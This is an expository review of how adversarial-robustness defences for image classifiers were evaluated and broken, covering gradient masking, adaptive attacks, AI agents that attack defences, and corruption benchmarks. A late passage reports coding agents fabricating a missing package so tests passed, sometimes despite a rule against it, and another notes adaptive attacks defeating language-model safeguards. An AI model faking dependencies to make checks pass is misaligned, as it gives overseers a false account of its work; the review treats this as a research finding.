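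*Random* gradients arise when a defence involves chance. One ImageNet defence resized each picture to a random size and placed it at a random position in a larger frame, which allows about 12,500 combinations. A change that fools the model under one combination may fail under the next, so the gradient from a single run is a poor guide for an attacker. When its designers attacked a small fixed set of combinations, the model still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had originally got right. They called an attack over many more combinations "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the 32.8% to 0.0% by drawing new random combinations at every step and following the average of their gradients, a technique called expectation over transformation.

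*Vanishing* gradients (and their opposite, exploding ones) come from very long chains of computation. A defence called PixelDefend uses a generative model to adjust a picture, pixel by pixel, to look more like an ordinary photograph. The gradient has to pass back through every adjustment, and multiplying many small slopes gives a number close to zero. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and described an attack on the whole chain as too difficult and too computationally demanding. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 9% by skipping the chain when they computed the gradient. An attacker can also avoid the chain by searching only among pictures that the clean-up step would leave unchanged.

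These failures show up in test results if somebody looks for them. An attack with one step should not beat an attack with many. Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks, and random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. An attack's success rate should rise with its perturbation budget, and with an unlimited budget it should reach 100%, since the attacker could then replace the whole picture. In a recent case, the black-box transfer attack on Habibi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model found more failures than the white-box tests did.

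### Thermometer encoding before and after

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, was based on the idea that networks are vulnerable because they respond largely linearly to their inputs. Its authors, including Goodfellow, tried to break that linearity by replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it is above 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6. A value of 0.69 gives the same row, but at 0.71 the seventh digit changes to one. The network's output therefore stays constant until a pixel value crosses a threshold, then jumps, so the ordinary gradient is zero almost everywhere.

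The authors knew this, so they designed their own attack for the stepped input. Under that attack, with the usual budget of 8/255, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50% for the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added. Oddly, adversarial examples made for a different model lowered the 80% to 67%, although that attack used less information about the defended model.

Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the model's predictions, but replaced its steps with a smooth ramp when computing gradients. Robust accuracy fell from 50% to 0% for the encoding alone, and from 80% to 30% for the encoding with adversarial training. Adversarial training without the encoding scored 47% in the same study, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. This was probably because the network had been trained against the defence's own weak attack and not on strong adversarial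 examples.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests, 2020

Testing with adaptive attacks then spread quickly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) puts the share of defences with such tests at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then picked 13 recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, almost all of which had been through some adaptive test. They got around all 13. Twelve of the defence teams agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

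The table shows four of the results, all on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget is about 8 steps out of 255, except for the diverse ensemble, where it is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Robust accuracy in the original test | After re-testing | Main problem with the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | The gradient was valid only within tiny regions |
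| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Unstable arithmetic spoiled the gradient |
| Diverse ensemble | 48.4% | 0% | The attack took too few steps |
| Mixup inference, with adversarial training | About 57% | 43.9% | The attack averaged failed attempts |

k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its authors wanted to spoil the gradient and did so on purpose. A change of less than 0.1% to the input can switch a different set of outputs on, so the loss looks like a row of small plateaus. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which smoothed the plateaus into a slope.

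The error-correcting defence combines many networks, each trained to answer a different yes-or-no question about the class. Its authors plotted accuracy against attack budget and took the falling curve as evidence that they were not masking gradients. But accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey. No classifier could then score above about 10% on ten equally common classes, so the attack must have been failing. It failed because two mathematical steps that cancel out on paper lose precision in a computer. Robust accuracy dropped below 20% once the testers removed those steps, and repeated runs aimed at each wrong class lowered it further.

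The original paper on the diverse ensemble, a group of networks trained to disagree in their wrong answers, tested it with an attack of 10 steps, each a tenth of the budget. The gradients seem to have been fine, but an attack that short can reach the edge of the budget only by moving in a straight line. Making the steps three times as large cut robust accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 50 steps lowered it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three attempts per picture to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted picture and works back towards the original, reduced it to zero. The original paper had listed several attacks, but three of them were so similar that when one failed, the others were likely to fail too.

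Tramèr and colleagues found that the original adaptive tests missed so much because many teams had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had built attacks with several competing goals, which are hard to optimise. The attacks Tramèr and colleagues used instead were consistently simpler, usually plain gradient ascent on a well-chosen loss, and needed only techniques already in the literature. No single attack worked on all 13 defences, so they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, although researchers have since used AI agents to try to automate them.

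### Planting a fault to test the test

This re-testing was slow, because showing that a published test was too weak meant building a stronger attack and breaking the defence. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed an easier check, which plants an adversarial example in the model and sees whether the attack from the published test finds it.

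The check runs on each test photograph and depends on most classifiers having two parts. The feature extractor, which is every layer except the last, turns a picture into a list of numbers. The last layer, called the readout, turns that list into a score for each class.

1. Draw 999 random altered versions of the photograph from inside the perturbation budget, keeping a small gap to its edge. Draw one more version at the very edge, in a corner where every pixel value has moved by the full 8 steps.
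2. Put the original and all the altered versions through the feature extractor, which stays exactly as it was.
3. Throw away the old readout and train a new one with only two classes. The original and the 999 inner versions belong to class A, and the version at the edge belongs to class B. If the new readout can't separate them perfectly, skip this photograph.
4. The new model now has a guaranteed weakness. It puts the original in class A, and there is at least one picture within the budget that it puts in class B.
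5. Run the defence authors' own attack on the new model, starting from the original photograph. Record whether it finds any picture in class B.

The check measures the share of photographs on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. A strong attack should come close to 100%, since every photograph has an adversarial example to find. The check keeps the old feature extractor so that anything in those layers that distorts the gradient is still there. It also rescales the new readout so that its scores cover the same range as the old ones, since very large scores can make the gradient vanish.

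This check would be too easy if half of all the pictures within the budget belonged to class B, because any attack would find one. The tester therefore puts the readout's dividing line very close to the planted picture, so that only a small region within the budget counts as class B, and also runs a purely random search for comparison. If an attack does no better than random search, passing the check is little evidence that the attack works.

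Zimmermann and colleagues applied the check to 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images, and the original evaluations of 11 failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues then became the first to break the other two.

The first of these was a training method with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. Its authors' attack found the planted example for only 4% of the photographs. Because of a mistake in the code, some statistics inside the network that should stay fixed after training kept changing while the attack ran. With those statistics frozen and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack found every planted example and cut the defence's robust accuracy to 1% or less.

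The second defence was a detector, which needs two versions of the check. In one, the tester plants a picture that the detector lets through. In the other, the tester plants a picture that the detector catches and reverses the detector's verdicts. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but should struggle to pass both. The attack in the defence's original evaluation targeted only the classifier, and it scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 99% on the check, and the defence's reported figure of 99% fell below 12%.

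Two flawed evaluations passed the check. In one, the attack was sound but used the wrong labels. It moved each picture away from the class the model had predicted instead of the true class, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The check can't catch this mistake because the model with planted examples always classifies the original photograph correctly, so the two labels are the same. In the other evaluation, the planted examples were too easy to find, and random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

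For four of the 13 defences, the later attacks that broke them also scored below 95% on the check, so the defences' true robust accuracy may be lower than those attacks showed.

### The same fault in newer models

A 2024 defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" looked like an exception. It gives the network several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions, takes a vote from several inner layers as well as the last one, and combines the votes with an unusual rule that discards extreme scores. Its authors had run AutoAttack. They had also shown that repeatedly changing a blank picture to make the model answer "cat" produces something like a cat, which suggests that the gradients are informative.

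Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, ran the planted-fault check, and the original attack passed on only 60% of the pictures. They then strengthened the attack in steps on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs. AutoAttack had left a robust accuracy of 61.8%, and ordinary PGD with 500 steps left 54.0%. Accuracy fell to 32.6% when they made the adversarial pictures on a copy of the model that used a plain average instead of the unusual voting rule, then tested the real model on them. Averaging gradients over the random noise lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps, more averaging and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%.

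On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, robust accuracy fell from 48% to 14%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a rise in attack success from 52% to more than 85%. Both success rates include the roughly 36% of pictures that the model gets wrong without any attack, so they overstate how many errors the attacks cause.

Re-testers also make mistakes. In the first version of this study, each stage of the attack measured its budget from the output of the previous stage, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's authors, found the error. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered pictures to disk and had a separate program test them against the original defence.

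Gradients can also mislead testers when nobody set out to build a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ordinary networks, trained to classify marks on paper ballots, that became so confident that rounding reduced the gradient to exactly zero. A modified version of AutoAttack's scale-free loss avoided this problem. *Keep It Real* (2025) suggests a simple way to spot such cases. Its researchers replaced the gradient of one compression-based defence with random noise and got about the same results, so the real gradient had probably given the attack no useful information. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, the code for testing defences that clean images with a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) has also produced incorrect gradients.

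Safeguards on language models show the same gap between fixed and adaptive tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adapted attacks. For most of them, the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks, but more than 90% of the adapted attacks succeeded.

### How far the failure rates generalise

Zimmermann and colleagues did not choose their 13 defences at random, so the 11 evaluations their check flagged don't give the rate at which published evaluations fail. Researchers had already broken 11 of the defences before the check existed. The result is better evidence about the check than about the field. The check flagged nine of the 11 evaluations already known to be flawed, a catch rate of 82% on a small and rather favourable sample. It also flagged the other two, which turned out to be flawed. None of the 13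 evaluations was sound, so the study can't show how often the check would reject a good one.

The re-evaluations also overlap, so adding their totals would count some failures twice. Six of these defences were among the 13 that Tramèr and colleagues had broken in 2020, and a seventh was thermometer encoding.

Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that peer reviewers had accepted and that each illustrated a different idea. They reported on every defence they initially selected, so they did not hide any that survived. Some of their choices looked doubtful from the start, though. They picked one defence because similar ones had already failed, and they wanted to know why its more thorough tests came out differently.

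The 2018 study comes closest to a fair sample, because it took every paper of a certain type from one conference. Seven of the nine defences failed (78%), but nine papers from one year are too few for a precise estimate. Defences did better in Croce and Hein's run of AutoAttack, where most models lost 10% accuracy or less. But AutoAttack is the same for every model, and it left the ensemble defence with 62% accuracy when tailored attacks cut it to 11%. Some of the models that did well against AutoAttack might therefore do badly against an adaptive attack. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences, and nobody has re-tested most of them.

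### What has held up

Adversarial training survived every one of these rounds. It solves a problem with two layers,

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ is a change within the budget and the other symbols are as before. The inner part looks for the change that hurts the model most, usually with PGD, and the outer part adjusts the parameters so that the model gets the altered picture right anyway. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues found that the best-known version passed all the checks for misleading gradients. Its attacks did succeed on many pictures, and the authors had reported that openly. Robust accuracy was 47% then, about three points above the RobustBench figure for the best-known model from that year, so later attacks have taken away very little.

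Some of the broken defences got what robustness they had from adversarial training. Mixup inference, which blends each picture with random others before classifying it, fell to 43.9% on re-testing. The underlying model, which had gone through a form of adversarial training, scored 42.5% without the blending. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences that added something to adversarial training ended up less robust than adversarial training alone, as thermometer encoding had.

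Certified defences have held up as well, but Zimmermann and colleagues note that their robustness had not reached that of adversarial training.

Adversarial training can look more effective than it is if the attack used in training is weak. *Auto-ART* cites work showing that TRADES, a popular variant, appears more robust than it is under some settings because of gradient masking. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, as it does on ImageNet. The 41 robust CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel could match to an undefended network of the same design were 7.9 percentage points less accurate than those networks on average. For ten such models on CIFAR-100, the gap was 14.0 points.

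*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites CIFAR-10 experiments in which robustness rose with model size and the amount of data but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered pictures also fool people. No model on RobustBench comes close to 90%, so that figure must be a projection. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues still count resistance to small changes to inputs as largely unsolved after a decade of work, and regard it as a toy version of the security problems that real systems face.

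## AI agents that test published defences

Re-testing a defence by hand takes expert time, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave the job to AI agents, which are language models that can read files, write and run code, and use the output to choose their next action. Carlini and Tramèr, both on the team, had already broken many defences themselves.

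### The task and the score

The agent receives a defence's source code, the paper describing it, a working way to run the defended model, a perturbation budget and 1,000 pictures. It must return 1,000 altered pictures that stay within the budget, which is 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 on MNIST. The agent may use any method, with no limit on time, money or failed attempts.

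A program scores each attack without human judgement. It runs the defended model on the pictures the agent returns, and counts the defence as broken if robust accuracy is less than half the model's accuracy on the original pictures. If the model gets 90% right before the attack, its robust accuracy has to be below 45% for the defence to count as broken. An agent that returned every picture unchanged would leave average accuracy at 85.8%.

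This threshold makes it hard to read the score as a catch rate. If a paper reports 80% robust accuracy and an agent reduces that to 50%, the paper's figure was badly wrong, but the defence doesn't count as broken. Even a perfect attacker would probably fail against some other defences. The RobustBench leader for CIFAR-10, for example, keeps well over half of its accuracy under AutoAttack. The set of defences includes TRADES and other kinds of adversarial training, so a score of 100% is probably out of reach, and nobody knows how many of the defences a perfect attacker could break.

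### Most of the defences would not run

To collect defences for the first version of *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues started with nearly all of the 612,495 papers uploaded to the preprint server arXiv in ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial machine learning, and the language model GPT-4o reduced those to 1,652 possible defences. The team dropped papers that didn't link to any code, then picked by hand 211 that were certainly defences and clearly differed from one another. Dozens of papers propose small variations on adversarial training, for example, and an attack on one would probably work on the others.

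They then tried to run the code and, after a few hours of work on each defence, got it working for only 46 of the 211 papers (22%). The usual obstacles were outdated libraries and missing instructions for installation or training. Carlini and colleagues stress that their failure to run the code doesn't make a paper wrong, since in many cases they hadn't managed to set up the right software. The 46 papers gave 51 implementations because some propose several defences and some defences have a second version by someone else.

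These 211 papers were easier to test because their authors had published code. When outsiders can't run a defence, its published score tends to go unchallenged. They have to rebuild the defence before testing it, as Carlini and Wagner did for seven detectors in 2017, and its designers can then object that the copy is faulty. The set is also skewed because it contains only defences that still run. The defences in the other 165 papers could be better or worse.

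For comparison, the team added 24 defences from a self-study course that Carlini and Kurakin had written at Google. These are versions of published defences, rewritten to be as simple and easy to analyse as possible. They resemble "capture the flag" (CTF) exercises, the puzzles that security specialists train on.

### What the agents broke

The table gives the final results from the ICML paper, except for the Claude 3.7 Sonnet row, which comes from the March version because the ICML abstract doesn't give a figure for that model.

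| Tester | Teaching versions broken (of 24) | Real implementations broken (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |

An agent's score on the exercises did not reliably predict how many real defences it would break. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored almost as well as Opus 4 on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much worse than 3.5 on the exercises but better on the real code. Some of the difference between the two sets of results may come from the ideas behind the defences, since the two sets don't contain the same ones. Most of it probably comes from the code, because the relevant lines in real research code are buried among many others.

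Giving a model a defence's paper and code and asking for an attack broke none of the defences, even with eight attempts at each. Carlini and colleagues therefore split the job into four steps that a human attacker would also follow, and the March version shows at which steps the model failed. The counts are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 51 real implementations.

1. Write a function that takes a picture as a block of numbers and returns the model's class probabilities. The agent managed this for 31.
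2. Make that function differentiable, so that it has a gradient. It managed this for 22.
3. Run the fast gradient sign method, a single step, to check that the gradient points somewhere useful. This worked for 13.
4. Extend the single step to an iterative attack such as PGD. This broke 11.

Of the 40 failures, 20 came at the first step, before the agent had attacked anything. Some defences process the picture in ways that are awkward to rewrite as operations on a block of numbers. Some use randomness, and the agent discarded correct functions because their outputs didn't exactly match the original's. Failures at the third step look more like the mistakes human testers make. In one case the agent wrapped the troublesome part of a defence in a custom gradient that returned the sum of the pixel values, which runs without error but gives an attacker no useful information.

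The models also had trouble with older code. None of them broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. So almost a third of the real set withstood these agents for a reason unrelated to robustness.

### What an agent's failure is worth

Human testers had already broken some of the same defences, so their results give a rough check on what the agents missed. In March 2025, the best agent cut the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All from 85.0% to 2.0%, finding the same flaw as Tramèr and colleagues. On the error-correcting codes, which Tramèr and colleagues had reduced to under 5%, no agent got below 62.9%. The "ensemble everything everywhere" defence fell only from 85.2% to 83.7%, which would have made it look robust, but Zhang and colleagues had brought it down to 11.3%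 on a smaller sample of photographs.

Suppose 80 of 100 published defences are seriously flawed and an agent breaks 37 of those 80. Of the 63 defences it fails to break, 43 (68%) are flawed. A reader who was 80% sure that a defence was flawed should still be 68% sure after the agent has tried and failed to break it.

The planted-fault check that Zimmermann and colleagues proposed could show which of these failures to ignore. Its steps are mechanical, so an automated test could include it.

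### Caveats, and the age of the scores

One of several limits that Carlini and colleagues list is that some of the defences have published breaks, so a model may have seen the attack, or even its code, during training. In March 2025 they doubted that this mattered, partly because scores were so low and partly because giving the model the attack paper didn't help much. Both reasons depend on the models being weak. A much better agent might be able to use what it had read, so a high score today would be harder to interpret. Carlini and colleagues suggest updating the set with new defences.

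They also say that breaking a defence in the benchmark doesn't settle whether the defence works, because they may have chosen poor settings or simplified some defences in order to run so many at once. Research code is also messier and less documented than commercial code, but much shorter. Some defences can be broken by attacks that need no gradients, so an agent may sometimes succeed without doing the difficult part of the job.

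The scores date from mid-2025, and agents have improved greatly since. Nobody seems to have published a rerun with 2026 models. Carlini's page *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* lists logs only for models from early 2025 and before, and *Auto-ART*, from April 2026, still quotes the March 2025 figures. The 37% is therefore probably a lower bound on what agents can do now.

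### Can newer agents get the code running?

Evidence on the first obstacle, running other people's code, is more recent. In CORE-Bench, agents rerun the published code of research papers to recover the results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that the top agent now gets 100% on a corrected version and the next four get 97.4%. But *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code is known to work, which is like testing agents on the 46 papers and leaving out the 165.

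Salunkhe and colleagues took 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers as published and asked four agents to reproduce one chosen result from each. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained weights, 27% where it had to train the model itself, and 15% where there was no code. Three of the four agents used open-weight models, and none used a top model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so stronger agents would probably do better. Computing power wasn't the main obstacle, since failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average. Of the 687 papers whose releases the team could fully check, a third came with code, data and weights. Without the weights, a tester has to retrain the defence and so is, strictly speaking, testing a different model from the published one.

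Agents can also get past a missing piece of software by inventing it. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, built small projects that needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to obtain. With one set-up tool and the model Qwen3.5 Plus, the agent wrote a fake replacement in all 16 runs, and the project's tests then passed. When the instructions included a rule against this, the agent still did it in 15 of 24 runs. Neither of the two models Matter tried wrote a fake package in a simpler tool that combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem.

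This would be a serious fault in robustness testing. If the missing package does the defence's clean-up step and the agent writes its own version, any attack that follows breaks the agent's version instead of the published one. AutoAdvExBench guards against this by checking the pictures against a copy of each defence that people got running first. A fully automated service would have to produce that copy without people, and Carlini and colleagues could not get one running for most of the papers.

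### What cheap testing would change

The agents of March 2025 cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. Attacking all 75 would have cost at most about $280 and taken one or two days on a machine with a single graphics card. If a researcher needs three hours to get working code for each of the 211 papers, set-up takes more than 600 hours. Most of the work is therefore in set-up, which only needs doing once if somebody saves the result. *ReproBridge* (2026) tried saving it for machine-learning experiments in general. Keeping the repaired code, the software environment and a short guide raised the success of four coding agents by 5.5 to 23.2 percentage points and cut their costs by about a fifth.

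At these prices, a conference could ask for an automated attack on every defence it receives, and a developer could repeat the test after each change to a model. *Claudini* (2026), in which agents devised new attacks on language models, proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any defence. Automated search would catch many careless evaluations before publication, such as those that run an attack for too few steps. Researchers could also test old defences against each new attack soon after it appeared, instead of years later when a team took an interest.

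AI agents can already run routine tests cheaply and reliably when the tests follow a fixed recipe. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave agents a written procedure for checking models that predict breast cancer or deaths in intensive care. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs with scores that matched the reference scores, at a total cost of $12 and $8 respectively. However, the procedure's only gradient test was the fast gradient sign method, which is weak, and none of the runs required the agent to work out how a particular defence was making the test results misleading.

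Cheaper testing by AI agents wouldn't settle every dispute. In a 19-day event in 2026, 1,221 participants with coding agents examined 2,226 papers from the ICML conference. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 of them, according to a summary of Abid's post *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. Such conflicts are easier to resolve in robustness testing, because one working adversarial example outweighs any number of failed attacks. When the first agent finds no such example, a second agent's failure adds little evidence that the defence works if both run the same model and make the same mistakes.

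The agents also attack only within the limits that people set. A task that allows each pixel value to change by at most 8 out of 255 excludes rotated pictures and large patches, so an agent could break every defence in the set without trying the change that makes a deployed model fail.

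## Corruption tests for models that have already seen corrupted images

Corruption tests measure how often a classifier fails on photographs damaged by things like rain on the lens, a shaky hand or heavy compression. This damage can change pixels by far more than 8 steps out of 255, though nobody chose it to fool a model. The tests were easy to interpret when models learned only from clean, hand-checked photographs. A model trained on web-scraped data has probably seen blurred and compressed pictures already, so it may score well only because the damage is familiar.

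### Three shifted versions of ImageNet

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet validation photographs damaged by 15 computer-generated corruptions, including grainy noise, blur from motion or poor focus, snow, frost, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption comes in five strengths, which gives 75 damaged versions of every photograph. An adversarial test searches for the worst change within a set limit, whereas ImageNet-C measures average performance over the same list of changes for every model.

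For each corruption c, they add up the model's error rates at the five strengths and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ of the model) / (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ of AlexNet)

Dividing by AlexNet's errors makes corruptions of different difficulty comparable, since fog hides more than a change in brightness does. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios over all 15 corruptions. ResNet-50, a standard network, scored 76.7%. On undamaged photographs it made only 55% as many mistakes as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so it lost much of its lead on corrupted ones. Its error rate also rose slightly more than AlexNet's did. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that networks had become more accurate but hardly any better at coping with damage.

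Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions in their ImageNet-C benchmark, because a model trained on them will look more robust than it is. For tuning, they supplied four other corruptions, such as spatter from rain or mud.

ImageNetV2 contains no artificial damage. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection as closely as they could. They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from a similar period, gave crowd workers the original instructions and ended up with 10,000 new test photographs. Every model they tried did worse on these, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new scores well:

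new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones, which is evidence against the explanation that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test photographs. If that were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most.

Much of the drop came from the test set. Recht and colleagues had matched the new photographs to the old ones by the share of crowd workers who accepted each picture's label, using about ten workers per picture. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that ratings from so few workers are noisy, and that the new pictures came from a pool with many doubtful ones, so some doubtful pictures got high ratings by luck. With 40 workers per picture, the acceptance rate was 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for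 this left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. The new photographs were harder, so most of the failures that ImageNetV2 seemed to uncover are weak evidence of how models cope with new data.

ImageNet-R (R for "renditions") produced a much larger drop in accuracy. For *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected 30,000 images of paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries, origami figures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's creators had told their workers to accept only photographs. ResNet-50's error rate was 7.9% on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes and 63.9% on the renditions.

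Pre-training ResNet-50 on about ten times as many labelled ImageNet pictures barely lowered its error on ImageNet-R, to 62.8%. But pre-training a larger network on about a billion Instagram pictures cut its error from 57.5% to 24.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that Instagram has many artistic renditions, and that they couldn't tell whether ImageNet-R's pictures were of a new kind for this network without looking at its training images. The same doubt now applies to most tests of web-trained models.

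### What a corruption score predicts

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions to check whether easy-to-run artificial tests such as ImageNet-C show how a model will cope with all the changes it meets in use. The study first had to separate robustness from accuracy, because more accurate models usually do better on every test.

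Suppose model A gets 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on a shifted one, while model B gets 90% and 76%. B has the higher score on the shifted test, but only because it is better in general. Taori and colleagues defined *effective robustness* as the accuracy on the shifted test minus what one would expect from a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the ordinary accuracy, acc₂ is the shifted accuracy and β is a line fitted to models without special robustness training. With the ImageNetV2 line, the expected scores are 68.6% for A and 79.7% for B, so A is 6.4 points above expectation and B is 3.7 points below.

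Taori and colleagues then compared each model's effective robustness to artificial corruptions with its effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. For PGD attacks the correlation was −0.05. Most methods that improved models on the artificial tests did not improve them on the natural ones. Training on larger and more varied datasets helped in several cases, but even the best example only cut the ImageNetV2 drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

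Hendrycks and colleagues disagreed. They gathered 1,000 photographs from Flickr that were already blurry and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. Training with one combination of artificial alterations also cut ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, although the renditions in ImageNet-R were not designed as a corruption test.

I think both groups can be right, because the natural tests differ so much. Few of the photographs in ImageNetV2 are damaged, so there is little reason for resistance to noise to help, and much of the drop that Taori and colleagues hoped to predict came from harder photographs. In another of Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, a model learned to recognise types of shop from North American street photographs. Its error rose from 27.2% to 28.6% with an older camera and to 56.7% in France, where the buildings look different.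 The best alteration method only reduced the French figure to 55.4%. Taori and colleagues left open the possibility that particular corruptions predict particular natural shifts. A corruption score seems to be a fair guide only to failures that resemble the corruptions.

### How web-scraped data breaks the rule

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the test corruptions, which was easy to avoid while the training set was ImageNet. Researchers who train on web-scraped data break this rule unintentionally, because the web is full of blurry, grainy, foggy and heavily compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched the LAION-400M dataset for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found pictures with similar damage in all four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects). They argue that models trained on LAION have probably seen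 every realistic corruption.

A comparison with models trained on generated images, which are usually clean, supports this. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), a CLIP model trained on real images scored 68.3% on undamaged photographs and 44.1% on photographs with one type of noise, keeping about 65% of its accuracy. The version trained on generated images fell from 55.1% to 19.9%, keeping 36%. The paper explains the difference by saying that real datasets already contain such damage. But generated images differ from real ones in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that damage.

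Something similar had already happened with hand-checked data. Developers often train models on altered copies of their photographs, and many of these alterations raised scores on ImageNet-C. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) introduced ten other corruptions, including checkerboards and sparkles. According to Li and colleagues, it showed that the alterations worked well only because they resembled the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

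### Six distortions that the web should not contain

Li and colleagues built LAION-C to replace ImageNet-C for web-trained models. They grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat, chair and fruit, and chose 273 validation photographs for each category. They applied six distortions to every photograph, each at five strengths, which gives about 131,000 pictures.

- *Mosaic* replaces each small tile of the photograph with a piece of another photograph that has a similar average colour.
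- *Glitched* slides random strips of the picture sideways and shifts its colour channels, like a corrupted video file.
- *Vertical Lines* redraws the picture as short, slightly bent vertical strokes, each in the average colour of the area it covers.
- *Geometric Shapes* scatters 150 to 1,000 overlapping squares, circles and stars over the picture.
- *Stickers* pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
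- *Luminance Checkerboard* divides the picture into a 14 by 14 grid and makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.

The corruption strengths were tuned so that either people or a mid-sized model could only guess at the hardest level. With 16 classes, guessing is right 6.25% of the time. At the hardest level, the stickers hide about 92% of the object and the shapes about 93%.

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that these pictures are less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C's are. One is the search just described, which easily found ImageNet-C's corruptions. Another is that models that score about equally well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C get very different, and often much lower, scores on LAION-C. This is the weakest of the three, because a test can be hard for reasons other than unfamiliarity, as a set of plain grey squares would be.

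The last is a distance between collections of pictures, called the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A network turns every picture into an embedding, and the FID compares the average and the spread of the two sets of embeddings:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

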